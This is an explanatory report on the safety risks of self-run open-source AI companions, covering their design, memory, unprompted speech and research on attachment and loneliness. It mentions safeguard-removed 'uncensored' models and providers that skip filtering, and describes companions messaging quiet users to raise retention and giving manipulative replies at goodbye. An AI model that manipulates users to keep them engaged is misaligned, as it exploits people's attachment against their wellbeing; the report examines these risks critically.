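# Safety risks of open-source AI companions that stay present and can run on any language model

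## What these programs are and how they work

An AI companion is a program that plays a lasting character, such as a friend, a partner or a fictional figure, and talks with the same person over weeks or months. The best-known examples, Replika and Character.AI, are hosted companion services, meaning one company runs both the program and the language model that writes the replies. Since 2023, hobbyists have also built free versions that anyone can install at home. These can keep a microphone open, save what the user tells them, start conversations, and work with almost any language model the user picks.

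An open-source AI companion has two parts. The companion application is the program the user sees and hears, and it handles the character, memory, microphone and voice. The backend is the language model that writes the companion's words, either on the same computer or on a remote server. A company that runs a hosted service controls both parts. When users run the application at home, they choose the backend, and the application's developers have no control over that choice.

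Most research on how companions affect people has studied hosted services. Outsiders know how the self-run programs work internally mainly from their developers' documentation, which is good evidence of what the software is meant to do but weaker evidence of how well it does it.

### Four projects

Open-LLM-VTuber and Project AIRI both began as attempts to copy Neuro-sama, a closed-source AI character with an animated body that chats and plays games on live streams. (A VTuber is a streamer who appears as an animated figure.) According to Project AIRI's *Introduction*, nobody can talk to Neuro-sama once the stream is over, so the project offers a version that people can own.

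Open-LLM-VTuber's *Project Overview* presents the program as a "virtual girlfriend, boyfriend, intelligent assistant" or whatever else the user wants. It runs on Windows, macOS and Linux and displays an animated figure on the screen. In "desktop pet" mode, the figure appears without a window and stays on top of every other program. The companion can receive images from the camera and screen, operate a web browser, and speak in a voice cloned from a recording. A setting also lets it speak unprompted, not only in reply to the user.

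AIRI is similar but puts more emphasis on playing games such as Minecraft with the user. It has a browser version that works on phones and a desktop version that can use a model on the same machine. Its developers, Moeru AI, call themselves an online hobby group. One of them, nekomeowww, says the contributors are unfunded and reports personally paying the most active ones, though the group also has partnerships with companies that build similar products.

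GLaDOS Personality Core is named after the sarcastic artificial intelligence in the *Portal* video games. *GLaDOS Personality Core* (dnhkng) traces the idea to the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022. The program has a camera, a microphone and a speaker, and it can control household devices. Unlike most voice assistants, it does not wait for a wake word such as "Hey Siri". One version runs on a single-board computer with 8 gigabytes of memory.

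SillyTavern, by contrast, is built for typed role-play. Its developers started it in February 2023 from an older project, TavernAI, and more than 300 people have contributed since. Optional extensions add speech recognition and an "idle" function, which prompts the character to continue after the user has gone quiet. SillyTavern centers on the character card, a file that gives a companion's name, personality, history and relationship to the user. Users write their own cards or download other people's.

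The number of people who use these programs is hard to establish. GitHub, where the projects publish their code, counts how many account holders have starred each project. AIRI had 42,900 stars on Moeru AI's page in late July 2026, up from 37,091 on 5 April according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. SillyTavern had about 30,400 in July 2026, according to DEV.co, which sells installations of it. Trendshift's *Open-LLM-VTuber/Open-LLM-VTuber* page listed 14,700 for Open-LLM-VTuber in mid-November 2026, and SourcePulse's *GLaDOS by dnhkng* listed 5,123 for GLaDOS in January 2026.

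Starring a project on GitHub takes one click and doesn't show that someone has installed it, while a person can run the software for years without a GitHub account, so star counts could overstate or understate the number of users. Daily star counts also rise with publicity. Open-LLM-VTuber rarely gained more than 25 stars a day that autumn, but it gained 93 on 22 October, the day a post on X recommended it as a companion that works offline. The pattern of forks, which are copies of the code under another account, is even odder. Trendshift logged 306 in 61 days, almost half of them on four days in October when stars stayed flat. The developers seem to lack better numbers themselves, since they ask users in Open-LLM-VTuber's *Frequently Asked Questions* to let them know "that real people are actually using our project".

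### One spoken exchange, step by step

GLaDOS has the most detailed public description of how it handles a spoken conversation. A user might say to it, "I'm going to bed, turn the lamp off."

The microphone stays on the whole time. It takes 16,000 sound samples a second, which the application splits into 32-millisecond chunks of 512 samples each. A small model called a voice activity detector estimates the probability that each chunk contains speech, and the application treats anything above 0.8 as somebody talking. The detector distinguishes speech from other noise but doesn't recognise the user, so even the companion's own voice can set it off. In the troubleshooting notes for GLaDOS, dnhkng recommends headphones or a microphone with echo cancellation if the companion keeps answering itself.

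The detector responds only after the speaker has started, so an opening word such as "I'm" might be lost. To prevent this, the program always keeps the latest 800 milliseconds of sound (25 chunks) and adds them to the start of the recording. An early description of GLaDOS calls this a circular buffer, in which new sound overwrites the old. The program is therefore recording all day, though it discards nearly everything within a second.

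The application then waits for a pause of 640 milliseconds, which it treats as the end of the sentence. A shorter wait would cut off people who stop to think, and a longer one would make every reply feel slow. A speech recognition model then turns the recording into text, which goes into a priority queue ahead of anything the companion was preparing to say unprompted.

The sentence about the lamp then becomes one small part of a much longer request to the backend. dnhkng lists what the model receives, in this order:

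1. The system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every request. In GLaDOS these describe the personality and can include sample exchanges for the model to imitate.
2. Short notes on the weather, the news, the view from the camera and the companion's simulated mood. Separate background processes keep these up to date.
3. The user's stored preferences.
4. Adjustments from an "observer agent", a process that monitors the companion's behaviour and corrects it within set limits.
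5. Descriptions of the available tools, and data from them.
6. The conversation so far, in shortened form if it has grown too long.

The user's new message comes last. The other programs assemble requests in a similar way, and SillyTavern's documentation describes the user's text as one part of a single combined request. A character card is included in the system prompt. So whoever writes the card, the stored notes or the tool descriptions influences what the companion says, as does the user.

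The model can answer with words, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a request for the application to do something, such as switch off a lamp. The application carries out the request and sends the result back to the model, which can then comment on it. Tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to other software.

The application sends each sentence to the voice synthesiser as soon as the model has written it, so the user hears the start of a reply while the model is still writing the rest, as SourcePulse explains. This shortens the wait but leaves little opportunity to check the whole reply before the user hears any of it. If the user talks over the voice, playback stops and the application trims the reply in the conversation history.

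All this engineering is meant to produce a response in under 600 milliseconds, the point at which the developer dnhkng thinks conversation "stops feeling stilted". The figure is a target rather than a measured result. It cannot include the pause at the end of the user's turn, which alone takes 640 milliseconds. If GLaDOS just met the target, it would start to answer about 1.2 seconds after the user's last word. On slower hardware the wait is longer.

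Hackaday describes the same chain of detector, transcriber, language model and synthesiser in Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot from the AI company Hugging Face, and points out that owners can replace any part without changing the others.

### How the companion remembers

Language models keep nothing from one request to the next. *Add Long-Term Memory to a Chat App*, a guide by the database maker Weaviate, uses the term "stateless" for this. The application creates the appearance of memory by saving text and inserting some of it into later requests. It cannot insert everything because each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once.

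GLaDOS has long-term memory on by default. According to GLaDOS's *MCP Integration*, this memory consists of two files in the user's home folder, one for facts and one for summaries of conversations by session, day or week. Each fact is stored with its source and an importance score between 0 and 1. The model can store facts by making a tool call. When a conversation grows too long and the application condenses it, a background process also picks out facts worth keeping and saves them. All of this can happen without the user asking or noticing, although the text version of the program has a menu for managing stored facts.

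The application retrieves facts by matching keywords and ranks important and recent ones higher. A search for "dog" would miss a note that reads "Rex was ill in March" unless the model also searched for "Rex". The developers chose keyword matching deliberately and leave questions of meaning to the model. As a result, if the background process mistakes a joke for a fact, the joke stays in the file and can reappear in a request months later.

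Open-LLM-VTuber bases its long-term memory on a system called Letta, though this does not appear to be the standard setting, since the default is a simpler component named "basic_memory_agent". Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* distinguishes memory blocks from older messages and archives. Memory blocks hold things like the companion's persona and basic information about the user, and they go into every request. The model has to search the older messages and archives. Open-LLM-VTuber also saves chat logs, so a user can reopen an old conversation.

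SillyTavern gives users several ways to supply the model with context. One extension summarises the chat. Another, Chat Vectorization, finds earlier messages relevant to the current one and adds them to the request, though SillyTavern's developers warn that Chat Vectorization does not guarantee "improved memory of any sort". Users can also write background entries in advance, called World Info, which the program inserts when the conversation calls for them.

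In all these designs, the application stores the memory. A user who switches models keeps the character, the saved facts and the old conversations. The new model receives all of these but may behave quite differently.

### What "open" and "local" mean

"Open source" describes the application's code. SillyTavern uses the AGPL-3.0 licence and AIRI, according to Ecosyste.ms, uses the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone use, change and share the program, which includes deleting any safety features.

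An open-weight language model is one whose weights (the numerical parameters produced by training) anyone can download, run and alter. A safeguard-removed model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. People often share these models under the labels "uncensored" or "abliterated". Researchers compare models by their attack success rate, the share of test conversations in which a model shows the harmful behaviour they are testing for.

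An open-source companion can run on an open or a closed language model. Open-LLM-VTuber works with Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model that takes up 4.7 gigabytes on disk, and with Claude and Gemini, whose weights are not public. The user enters a web address, an access key and the name of a model. Open-LLM-VTuber's *Language Models (LLM)* states that nearly all the supported backends share one request format and the same code. For the application, a model on the user's computer differs from one in a remote data centre by little more than its address.

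Calling these programs "local" can mislead, because the language model may run elsewhere. SillyTavern is installed on the user's machine and stores the character card there, but it is only an interface. The quickest way to start chatting with it is through AI Horde, which generates the replies on a cluster of computers that SillyTavern's documentation describes as "run entirely by volunteers".

An AI companion can run some components on the user's device and others remotely. Open-LLM-VTuber has an offline mode in which, its developers promise, conversations stay on the device. In the *Quick Start* setup, speech recognition and the language model run locally, but the voice needs an internet connection, so the text of everything the companion says goes to a remote speech service. Users can also send all the heavy processing to outside companies, which is why the developers list the minimum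 hardware as "a computer", or a Raspberry Pi if the user insists on one.

### Which protections remain

Some protections are built into the model. Developers train most mainstream models to refuse certain requests, and an unaltered open-weight model keeps that training after download. Other protections depend on someone other than the user. A guard model is a second, usually smaller model that checks messages and flags or blocks unsafe ones, and it can restrict the user only if someone else runs it. Bans and age checks require an account that someone else can close or withhold. SillyTavern has a multi-user mode with password-protected accounts, but the server's owner controls them, and that owner may be a parent or the user.

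When a companion program uses a remote model, the company that runs the model can filter requests or cancel an API key. This safeguard is not reliable, because SillyTavern's list of supported services includes Mancer, whose explicit selling point is that it does not censor responses.

A hosted service can correct a fault for all its users in an afternoon. But Open-LLM-VTuber's developers state that the program's visible part has no automatic updates, and Trendshift recorded no merged code contributions to the project's main repository in the 61 days to 15 November 2026. Even a fix released quickly would reach only the users who downloaded it.

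The table shows what each arrangement makes possible. A company that could apply a protection may not apply it, or may apply it badly.

| Protection | Hosted companion service | User's own application, company-run backend | User runs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The company chooses the model and can retrain it | Depend on which model the user chooses | Remain in an unaltered open-weight model; mostly gone from a safeguard-removed one |
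| Message filters | The company can check every message, and the user cannot turn the check off | Some providers filter, others advertise that they do not | None, unless the user installs a guard model; the user can also remove it |
| Account bans | The company can close the account | The provider can cancel the access key, and the user can go to another provider | None |
| Age checks | The company can demand proof of age at sign-up | The provider can check the account holder, who may not be the person talking | None, apart from limits that the computer's owner sets |
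| Crisis referral | The company can look for signs of suicide risk and show a helpline | The provider can do so only through the text it sends back | Whatever the model writes from its training, or from instructions the user has left in place |
| Updates | The company changes the service for everyone at once | The provider updates the model; the user has to update the application | The user has to fetch every update, and a downloaded model stays as it is |

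## How the companion decides to speak without being asked

A language model writes only when it receives a request, so for a companion to speak unprompted, the application has to send a request that the user did not make or play a prewritten line. Programs differ in what triggers this and in whether they first check that the moment is suitable. The simplest use a clock. GLaDOS lets the model choose whether to speak, and researchers have trained another model to judge, second by second, whether to talk.

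### A plain timer

AITuberKit's *Idle Mode Settings* describes the clock design in a toolkit for building talking animated characters. Idle mode is off by default. Whoever sets up the character chooses an interval between 10 and 300 seconds, with 30 as the default. When the interval passes without input, the character can play a prewritten phrase, give a greeting for the time of day, or say something new that the language model writes from a template.

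The first two options are predictable because a person wrote every word. With the third, nobody knows beforehand what the character will say.

The developers suggest idle mode for digital signs and exhibition booths, where a character has to keep attracting strangers. In a home, the default setting could produce 960 remarks in eight hours without conversation. The timer has no information about what the user is doing. Its "evening" greeting covers 17:00 to 4:59, so a character left running overnight could say good evening at 4:00 while the user is asleep.

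Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, measured how often a smart speaker's unprompted speech comes at a bad time. They put a speaker in each of 20 shared dormitory rooms in South Korea for a week. About every 20 minutes, it asked the 40 residents, all students, whether this was a good time to talk. Of their 3,500 usable answers, 53% were yes. Students who had just come in from outside said yes 98% of the time, compared with 21% for those working or studying and 4% for those who had been asleep.

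The students had chosen the hours when the speaker could talk, but it still spoke 76 times while they were asleep. The researchers had told them to imagine a useful service, such as reordering groceries. People might be more patient with a companion they are fond of, but one that speaks on a timer would wake them just as often.

Another problem is that timers that start when the user stops talking treat silence as something to fix. Vapi's *Idle messages* recommends such timers to companies building voice agents on its hosted service, to "maintain engagement and reduce call abandonment". Silence on a business call may well mean the caller is confused or has a bad line, but at home it usually means the person is doing something else.

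WaifuStack's *Proactive AI* openly gives a commercial motive for unprompted messages. Suzune, the developer's hosted companion on Telegram, messages users who have gone quiet. The article reports that users who receive these messages have three times the 30-day retention of those who do not. This is weak evidence that the messages make people stay, because Suzune sends them only to users who already have a high "affinity" score with a character, and those users would probably have stayed longer anyway.

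The developer's admissions are easier to believe. The first version sent so many messages that it annoyed users within a week, and one user got a message at 4 a.m. The developer then cut the rate by about 60% and now treats quiet hours as essential.

Volunteers who give away a companion program have less reason to keep people talking than a company with subscribers does, but their software can still have that effect. A user who is trying to stop chatting may find an unprompted remark from SillyTavern's idle function as hard to ignore as the manipulative replies some hosted companions give when users say goodbye.

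### A loop that can choose silence

GLaDOS also has a clock, but the clock only starts a process that may end in silence. dnhkng describes it as follows:

1. Something triggers the loop. It can be a tick of the clock, a change in what the camera sees, or an update from a background process, such as the one that follows the news.
2. The trigger goes onto an event bus, a shared channel through which parts of the program notify each other.
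3. The program checks whether a cooldown, a minimum waiting time, has passed.
4. If it has, the program gathers the latest notes from its background processes.
5. These notes go to the language model, which can call a tool named "speak" or one named "do_nothing".

Requests from this loop wait in a separate queue from the user's speech, which takes priority ("User always wins," as dnhkng puts it). Synthetic Heart's *G.R.I.L.L.O* describes a companion that generates its own prompts at fixed intervals, to reflect or to sort through memories. These prompts also wait behind any real conversation.

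Giving the model the option of doing nothing is an improvement on a timer, provided the model uses it. According to WaifuStack, the model in Suzune, which has a similar choice, passes up 40 to 60% of its chances to write. But *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026), which used a benchmark of 1,182 samples to test when voice agents take the initiative, found that leading models were especially prone to over-triggering, or speaking when they should have stayed quiet. A system prompt that describes a character with an opinion about everything also gives the model a reason to choose "speak".

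The loop also depends on notes that may be wrong. GLaDOS's speech detector cannot distinguish the user's voice from other voices, so a line from a television drama can enter the queue meant for the user and take priority over everything else. A small vision model describes the camera's view in words, and the main model has no way to check the description. If the description is "man lying on the floor", the companion may respond as if the man had collapsed when he is doing sit-ups.

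An accurate description can also lead the companion to reveal something private. Suppose it has stored the fact that its owner takes an antidepressant, and the camera shows the owner at the table at nine in the evening. A reminder to take the tablet would be helpful if the owner were alone, but it would reveal the medication to any guests at the table. *Proactive behavior in voice assistants* (Bérubé, Nißen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies of assistants that speak first and found only one that took account of other people being present. In the dormitories, some students declined to talk to the speaker because a conversation would have disturbed their roommate.

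Cameras could improve the timing. Cha and colleagues' speaker compared photographs taken three seconds apart and talked when it detected movement. Students said yes to 82% of the prompts that came as they moved between activities, but to only 35% of those that came as they were leaving the room. GLaDOS reacts to changes in the camera view, which would occur in both situations. The model would have to work out from a short description whether its owner was sitting down for a break or hurrying to catch a bus.

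If the companion keeps answering itself, dnhkng also suggests turning off the "interruptible" setting. That should help, but presumably the user can then no longer silence the companion by talking over it.

Developers can add a stricter test before the companion makes an unprompted suggestion. *A Modular Prototype of Emotion-Aware Proactive Voice Agent with Live2D Embodiment* (Suh and Jeon, 2025) describes an animated companion that infers the user's emotion from their words. It shows a separate suggestion, such as a link to calming music, only when a score based on emotion and context passes a threshold. The score never passed the threshold in ten test sessions, and all the advice appeared in ordinary replies. Users waited an average of 7.1 seconds for a reply, long enough that it may no longer fit the moment.

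### A model trained to judge the moment

Suh and Jeon set their threshold by hand. In *Proact-VL*, Yan, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce the score itself, using recordings of people talking during video games. It is a research model for companions that comment on a game or coach the player.

Once a second, the model receives the latest second of video, anything the user has asked, and recent commentary. The input ends with a special marker that has no meaning of its own. A small additional network computes the probability that the companion should speak now from the model's internal state at that marker. If the probability reaches a fixed threshold, the model writes about one second of speech. Otherwise it records a silence. Whatever it writes becomes part of the input for the next second.

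Yan and colleagues chose a separate score instead of training the model to write a word that stands for silence. They did so because the chance of a particular word shifts with the settings used to generate text, which would make the threshold unreliable.

Training has to teach the model both what to say and when to say it. The model learns what to say by predicting the words of human commentators. To teach it when to speak, the researchers label each second according to whether the commentator was speaking. If *p* is the model's probability of speaking in that second, the penalty is −log *p* when the commentator was speaking and −log(1 − *p*) when the commentator was silent. With natural logarithms, a model that gives a 90% probability of speaking during a human silence receives a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives 10% receives a penalty of about 0.1.

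Commentators usually go on doing what they were doing a second earlier, so a model could score well by never changing state. To prevent this, the researchers give five times the weight to seconds in which the commentator starts or stops. They also add two penalties. The jitter penalty grows when *p* jumps around while the commentator's state stays the same, and the talkativeness penalty grows when the model's average *p* differs from the share of time the commentator spent speaking. The whole training objective is:

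total cost = word cost + 0.2 × (timing cost + jitter penalty + talkativeness penalty)

Without the penalties, the model's F1 score for timing fell from 60 to 11 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the model's speech that fell in seconds when the human also spoke with the share of the human's speaking time that the model covered. The researchers also measured timing error, roughly the number of seconds between the start of a human remark and the start of the model's nearest one, with extra penalties for stray remarks.

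The table compares Proact-VL with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that had no special training for this task.

| Setting | Proact-VL: timing error | Proact-VL: F1 | GPT-4o: timing error | GPT-4o: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting alone | 1.20 | 63.25 | 1.16 | 62.53 |
| Commenting with others | 0.71 | 77.44 | 3.42 | 58.80 |
| Guiding a player | 3.21 | 53.91 | 4.62 | 43.30 |
| All three game settings | 1.71 | 64.87 | 3.07 | 54.88 |
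| Everyday tasks filmed in first person | 0.32 | 45.82 | 15.23 | 16.36 |

Proact-VL did best when it had to take turns with other commentators. Its F1 scores were lowest for guiding a player and for everyday tasks, which are closer to what a companion does at home. Even in the games, a version with a threshold of 0.5 did about a third of its speaking during seconds when the human was silent.

The larger problem is that the model learned when to speak largely from professional broadcasters and popular streamers, whose job is to fill airtime. When choosing test clips, Yan and colleagues treated speech in roughly 30 to 70% of seconds as desirable. A companion that talked for half the evening would exhaust most people. The model also can't learn from a commentator's silences how to behave around an owner who is asleep, on the phone or crying.

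The threshold gives some control over how often the model speaks. At 0.1 the model talked almost continuously during a five-minute sample, and at 1.0 it never spoke. Anyone running such a model at home could raise or lower the threshold.

Fifteen human evaluators compared short clips in pairs, and Proact-VL won between 80 and 97% of its comparisons, depending on the game. Judging clips is different from living with the voice, though, and the longest test video lasted two hours. The researchers also removed offensive and inappropriate language from the training speech, which should improve what the model says but does little to control when it speaks.

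### Harmful remarks that no request preceded

Any of these designs can also produce a remark that is harmful in itself if a language model writes the words. The usual safeguard, training the model to refuse, depends on the user asking for something harmful. When GLaDOS's loop runs, the application sends the request, which contains things like the time, the weather and a description of the room, so the model has nothing to refuse.

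The camera note might read "woman at kitchen table, crying" while a stored fact records that her mother died in March and the character card specifies dark sarcasm. Each of these is harmless alone, but together they could lead the companion to make a cruel joke about her mother when the woman had done nothing to invite it.

When the companion speaks without being asked, there is no user message to filter. A safety filter would have to check the companion's own words before the voice synthesiser reads them out, with enough context to recognise why they are cruel. The companion should then stay silent, because a spoken refusal would make no sense to a user who has asked for nothing.

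Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and also affects its general manner, so an unaltered mainstream model is probably less likely to be cruel unprompted than one whose safeguards have been removed. However, a test that opens with a harmful request cannot measure the size of that difference.

Even a low rate of harmful remarks adds up when a companion talks all day. A companion that speaks every five minutes, the slowest setting in AITuberKit, makes 96 remarks in eight hours. If each remark independently had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a rate assumed here for illustration, the chance of at least one harmful remark that day would be 1 − 0.999^96, or about 9%. Over 30 such days, it would be about 94%. At AITuberKit's default of one remark every 30 seconds, it would be about 62% on the first day.

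Real remarks would not be independent. Each one can join the conversation history that the model reads before the next, so one harmful remark may be followed by more. If the average rate stays at 0.1%, the user still hears about one harmful remark every ten days on average, but they come in clusters. If each cluster had eight harmful remarks and fell within a single day, only about 1.2% of days would contain any. In the extreme case, where either all or none of a day's remarks are harmful, one day in a thousand would bring 96 harmful remarks. However the remarks depend on each other, the chance of hearing at least one harmful remark in a day cannot exceed 9.6% (96 times 0.1%), so the figure of 9% is close to the worst case for that average.

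An average can also hide large differences between users. If one companion in a hundred has a model and character card that together make a tenth of its remarks harmful, and the other 99 make no harmful remarks, the average is still 0.1%, but the owner of that one companion would hear nine or ten harmful remarks a day. Such differences are likely because users of self-run software choose both the model and the card.

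### How people receive unprompted speech

Researchers have studied reactions to unprompted speech mainly with smart speakers, cars and prototypes. Their results may not fully apply to self-run companions, particularly since Bérubé and colleagues left out assistants with an animated figure or a robot body. Suh and Jeon argue that an expressive face makes unrequested advice feel less intrusive, but they did not test this on users.

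Across the 21 studies in their review, Bérubé and colleagues found clear benefits only in emergencies and situations where safety was at stake. Elsewhere the results were mixed. Völkel and colleagues (2021), for instance, asked people to write conversations with an ideal assistant in nine situations. The assistant spoke first in only 8.1% of the conversations, although the share rose to 27.3% when the user was playing loud music and had noise-sensitive neighbours. When Mennicken and colleagues (2016) had people compare a very forward home assistant with a more reserved one, most preferred the reserved one, largely for privacy reasons. The forward one could seem like a "stranger living in their home".

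*May I Interrupt?*, an online survey about eight situations in which a smart speaker might start a conversation, found "surprisingly positive" ratings alongside worries about privacy. But respondents were rating imagined situations, and a real interruption can be harder to accept. In a pilot for the dormitory study, a participant was "very startled" when the speaker spoke up. Cha and colleagues added a soft chime before the question and used a gentler-sounding loudspeaker, which participants liked better.

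Unprompted speech can also be more convenient than having to ask. In *LLAMAPIE* (2025), participants wore an earpiece that listened to their conversations and whispered hints. Across 50 dialogues, they answered 37.0% of prepared questions correctly without help, 86.7% with unprompted hints, and 88.9% with an assistant they had to ask. The unprompted version disturbed the conversation less, partly because nobody else had to hear the user ask a machine a question. But its hints averaged fewer than two words and only the wearer could hear them, advantages that a chatty companion on a loudspeaker lacks.

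The case for speaking first is stronger for people who have difficulty starting an interaction themselves. Bérubé and colleagues give the examples of users with visual or cognitive impairments and people whose hands or eyes are busy. They also report that older adults in a study by Ding and colleagues (2022) preferred a voice-based dementia screening tool that took the initiative to one that waited for them. Medication reminders are another use, since a person who has forgotten a tablet will not ask about it. *Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers* (2021) lists these reminders, and checks on how patients are doing, as reasons to let speakers talk first. The study tested a modified Google Home with 13 participants over three weeks.

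Reminders and alarms hardly need a language model. A timer can trigger a prewritten message reminding someone to take a tablet, with no risk of a model generating something cruel. A companion that speaks unprompted to keep someone company needs a model to write its remarks, and there is less evidence about this use.

Someone who lives alone may go all day without hearing a voice, and a companion that waits to be addressed is of little use to a person who feels too low to start a conversation. WaifuStack describes the appeal of an unexpected message as the feeling that "she was thinking about me". The message came from a scheduled check of how long the user had been silent, so the feeling is mistaken, though it may be a comfort. Unprompted speech may also draw attention away from other people. In a study by Jarusriboonchai and colleagues (2014), summarised by Bérubé and colleagues, a voice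 assistant spoke up to get participants talking to another person, but they tended to talk more to the assistant.

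## What long use does to people

Constant availability, memory, a voice and a steady personality make a companion program pleasant company, but they may also make some people so attached to it that they see less of other people. Researchers have begun to test these features in trials that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot. The evidence comes almost entirely from hosted companion services, ChatGPT and chatbots run by researchers, so any conclusion about a program that users run themselves, such as GLaDOS, is an inference.

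### Why people might become attached

According to attachment theory, people form bonds with partners who seem safe and reliable. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that a companion program offers both with little or no burden on the user, since it answers at any hour and the user need not worry about annoying it. A friend may answer a call at 3 a.m. one night but not the next.

When a companion remembers earlier conversations, its relationship with the user has a history. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi argue in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) that fitting replies, continuity between conversations and an apparent personality can together make a program seem like somebody the user knows. A forgotten detail or an outage can then feel like trouble in the relationship.

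Until recently, only people could hold a long, varied conversation, so fluent text by itself can lead people to perceive a mind behind it, much as they see faces in clouds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this "linguistic pareidolia" and adds that knowing the speaker is a computer may not be enough to stop it.

### Warmth, memory and voice under test

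The largest of the trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied a chatbot's warmth. The researchers added a fixed pattern of numbers (a steering vector) to the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, and set its strength with a multiplier between −1 and +1. At +1 the model joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of its own, while at −1 it was cold and formal.

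Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether the model could see a participant's earlier chats and whether the participant discussed personal matters or politics.

People who had a warm version were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and felt 10 points better understood. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same weeks.

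In weekly ratings, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of dependency, though it is not a diagnosis. They estimate that warmth produced one extra case of it for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary regret that something was ending.

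Giving the chatbot a memory had almost no effect on attachment and none on wellbeing, although participants noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. One reason may be that warm versions seemed to know people personally even without access to earlier chats. Four weeks of short conversations also left little to remember. The trial can't rule out that people would become more attached to a companion with two years of stored facts about their lives, such as a marriage or an illness.

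*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared typing to ChatGPT with talking to it. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Some participants typed, some talked to a neutral voice, and others talked to a more expressive one.

For the same amount of use, people who spoke ended up very slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. The coefficient for the expressive voice was −0.03 on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale and −0.11 on a 1-to-5 emotional dependence scale.

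Comparing people at "the same amount of use" is also artificial, because voice changed how long they talked. They averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice, about 42% more than the 4.35 minutes with text. Adjusting for time removes the effect that critics of voice companions would worry about.

People who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. Among these heavier users, the advantage of voice over text shrank, and those given the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those using text. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so some may have talked more because they were already getting lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness across all participants could have been due to the chatbot or the time of year.

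People who typed also confided more than people who spoke. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because typing is more discreet in public, which doesn't matter to someone alone at home. Automated classifiers flagged 14% of the expressive voice's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of text messages. The researchers suspect that the voice sometimes cut people off. GLaDOS, which waits only for a short pause before replying, could also cut off a slow speaker.

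### Does it relieve loneliness?

Users and companies claim relief from loneliness more often than any other benefit, and in the short term it seems to be real. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a chatbot daily for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. Their ratings averaged 36.6 points before a session and about 7.6 points lower afterwards, a bigger drop than people predicted. The drop shrank over the week.

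People's ratings minutes after a pleasant chat are a poor guide to how they will feel over the following month. Kirk and colleagues also found that warm versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100. But after four weeks, the difference in emotional health between people using warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) With more than 2,000 participants, this result is good evidence that warmth made no meaningful difference to the average person's emotional health.

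*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three.

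Participants who saw Replika as more human also reported that it had helped their relationships with family and friends more. But their scores on a separate scale of social health showed no such link, so they may have been mistaken about the benefit. The trial was small, and the researchers had asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which must have limited how close they could get to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

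In a two-week trial described in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot named Sam or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and Sam did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%.

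Unlike new students, who have hundreds of possible friends within walking distance, a housebound person of eighty may have no company except a chatbot. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human ties. However, users who depended on it emotionally were lonelier than other users. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study with a similar result, in which the link between companion use and wellbeing was strongest among lonely adults.

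The Guangzhou survey collected answers only once and from a non-random sample, so it cannot show that the AI reduced anyone's loneliness. It does suggest that isolated people might benefit. The trials did not recruit the students or the British adults for being isolated, and an average across mostly sociable people could miss a real benefit for a few.

### A year of use, and two weeks without

Four weeks is a short time to study a companion that people may keep for years. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the first survey tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more by the second.

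Continued heavy use predicted lower wellbeing, mostly because those users spent less time with other people in person. Heavy use at the start did not predict lower wellbeing by itself. The effects were small, and the estimated effect of use on wellbeing through reduced human contact was −0.02 standard deviations.

The survey's dropouts, 63% of participants, may also have differed from those who stayed. The survey measured use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time, in the second round, so it cannot show which changed first. For example, someone becoming depressed might stop seeing friends and turn to Character.AI as a result.

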